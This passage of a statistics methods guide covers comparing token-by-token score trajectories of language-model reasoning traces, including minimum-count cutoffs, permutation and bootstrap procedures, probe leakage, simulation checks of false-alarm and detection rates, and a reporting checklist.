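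If the distance $d$ penalizes unequal length, the test is sensitive to length. If $d$ compares only the token positions that both traces reach, it ignores length itself, but it compares a short trace with only the opening of a long one. Cutting all traces at a position that nearly all of them reach makes the result easier to interpret.

### Positions with few traces

Few traces reach late positions, so the standard errors there are both large and unreliable. With five normally distributed observations, there is a 9% chance that the estimated standard deviation is less than half the true one, which more than doubles the t-value. Late positions can also make a maximum-statistic test less sensitive at all other positions, because they produce the highest t-values in many shuffles and so raise the threshold.

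The remedy is to set in advance a minimum number of questions per position, and to end the test where the data fall below it. The minimum should count questions rather than traces because traces from the same question are correlated. If that correlation is 0.5, 50 remaining traces from five questions carry about as much information as nine independent traces.

When comparing two models, a suitable rule is to stop at the last token where at least 50 questions have traces still running in both. Flipping signs does not change this count. Shuffling outcome labels can change the number of questions that have both a correct and an incorrect trace still running, so the researcher can either base the limit on the number of traces regardless of outcome or reapply the rule after each shuffle.

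We can also compare p-values instead of t-values across positions, since a p-value accounts for the number of observations. *Bootstrapping Max Statistics in High Dimensions* (2018) studies partial standardisation, which divides by the standard error raised to a power between 0 and 1, so that positions with a very small estimated standard error have less influence on the maximum.

### Repeating every step that uses the data

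Shuffling the group labels shows what chance alone would produce only if the whole analysis is repeated after each shuffle. Suppose a researcher compares two groups at 30 layers and reports the layer with the largest difference. If the layers were independent and each was tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive would be 79%. The researcher can correct for this by finding the largest difference across all layers again after each shuffle, then comparing the real maximum with the maxima from the shuffled data.

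Any other step that depends on the group labels also has to be repeated after each shuffle. Examples are registration to separate group templates and the choice of how much to smooth, if the researcher chose the amount to bring out a difference. Registration to one shared template that ignores the labels gives the same result after every shuffle of complete trajectories, so it only needs to be done once. In the bootstrap, even this registration has to be repeated for each resample, because the template changes when the questions do.

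Probes need the most care because they can separate even random labels in their own training data. Retraining the probe after every shuffle solves this but may take too long. A faster solution is to train the probe on half of the questions, then keep it fixed and run the test on the other half. The p-value is valid for that probe, but a different split might change it.

Combining the bootstrap with cross-validation can cause a less obvious error. A question that is drawn twice may land in both the training and test data, which makes the probe seem better than it is. Splitting the data by the original question identifier prevents this.

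### Checking the procedure where the answer is known

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* compares two samples from the same model as a check, since any difference between them is due to chance. Researchers can do the same with trajectories by generating two sets of traces from one model with different random seeds and analysing them as if they came from two models. This can reveal errors in the software, but a single comparison cannot show how often the procedure gives false alarms.

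To check the test's false positive rate, the researcher can simulate 1,000 data sets in which the two groups do not differ and run the complete analysis on each. The simulated scores should vary between questions, between traces and along each trace in the same way as the real ones. At the 5% level, about 50 of the 1,000 tests should be significant, and a count between 37 and 63 is consistent with a correct procedure. A count of 150 means that a step is wrong, often because the analysis treats traces of the same question as independent.

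Simulations are especially useful for checking how length affects a test. The researcher simulates scores that depend only on the question and gives the traces the lengths observed in the two real groups. In the earlier example, where every question had the same score in both models, a test comparing the survivor averages of 0.40 and 0.64 at token 1,500 would reject nearly every time. A test paired by question should reject in about 5% of data sets.

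The last step is to add a known difference, such as 0.05 between tokens 1,000 and 1,500, and count how often the procedure detects it. If it detects the difference in only 20% of data sets, a negative result on the real data is only weak evidence against a difference of that size. The simulations also show how far the reported start and end of the difference are from the true ones.

### What to report

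The wording of a result should match the test. FieldTrip advises against reporting a significant cluster test as "a significant cluster" between two time points. A researcher can instead write that the two groups differed in the range tested and that the difference was most pronounced around certain positions. *Enhancing reproducibility in developmental EEG research* gives the same advice and recommends adding effect sizes.

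Readers need the following information to judge a comparison of trajectories:

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Target quantity | The exact difference, the time scale, and which traces count |
| Sample | Questions, traces per question, and how many questions contribute to the comparison |
| Endings | Token cap, lengths, and shares of correct, incorrect and capped traces in each group |
| Remaining data | Questions and traces still running at several positions, and the minimum count |
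| Processing | Probe training data, layer, smoothing and alignment, and which of these used the group labels |
| Resampling | What the shuffles or draws moved, how many there were, and which steps each repeated |
| Test | The statistic, any threshold, and the correction for multiple positions |
| Result | The size of the difference with a simultaneous band, as well as the p-value |
| Separate results | Differences in length, timing and height |
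| Calibration | False-alarm rate without a difference, and detection rate for a difference of stated size |
| Choices made in advance | Which of the above the researcher fixed before seeing the comparison |
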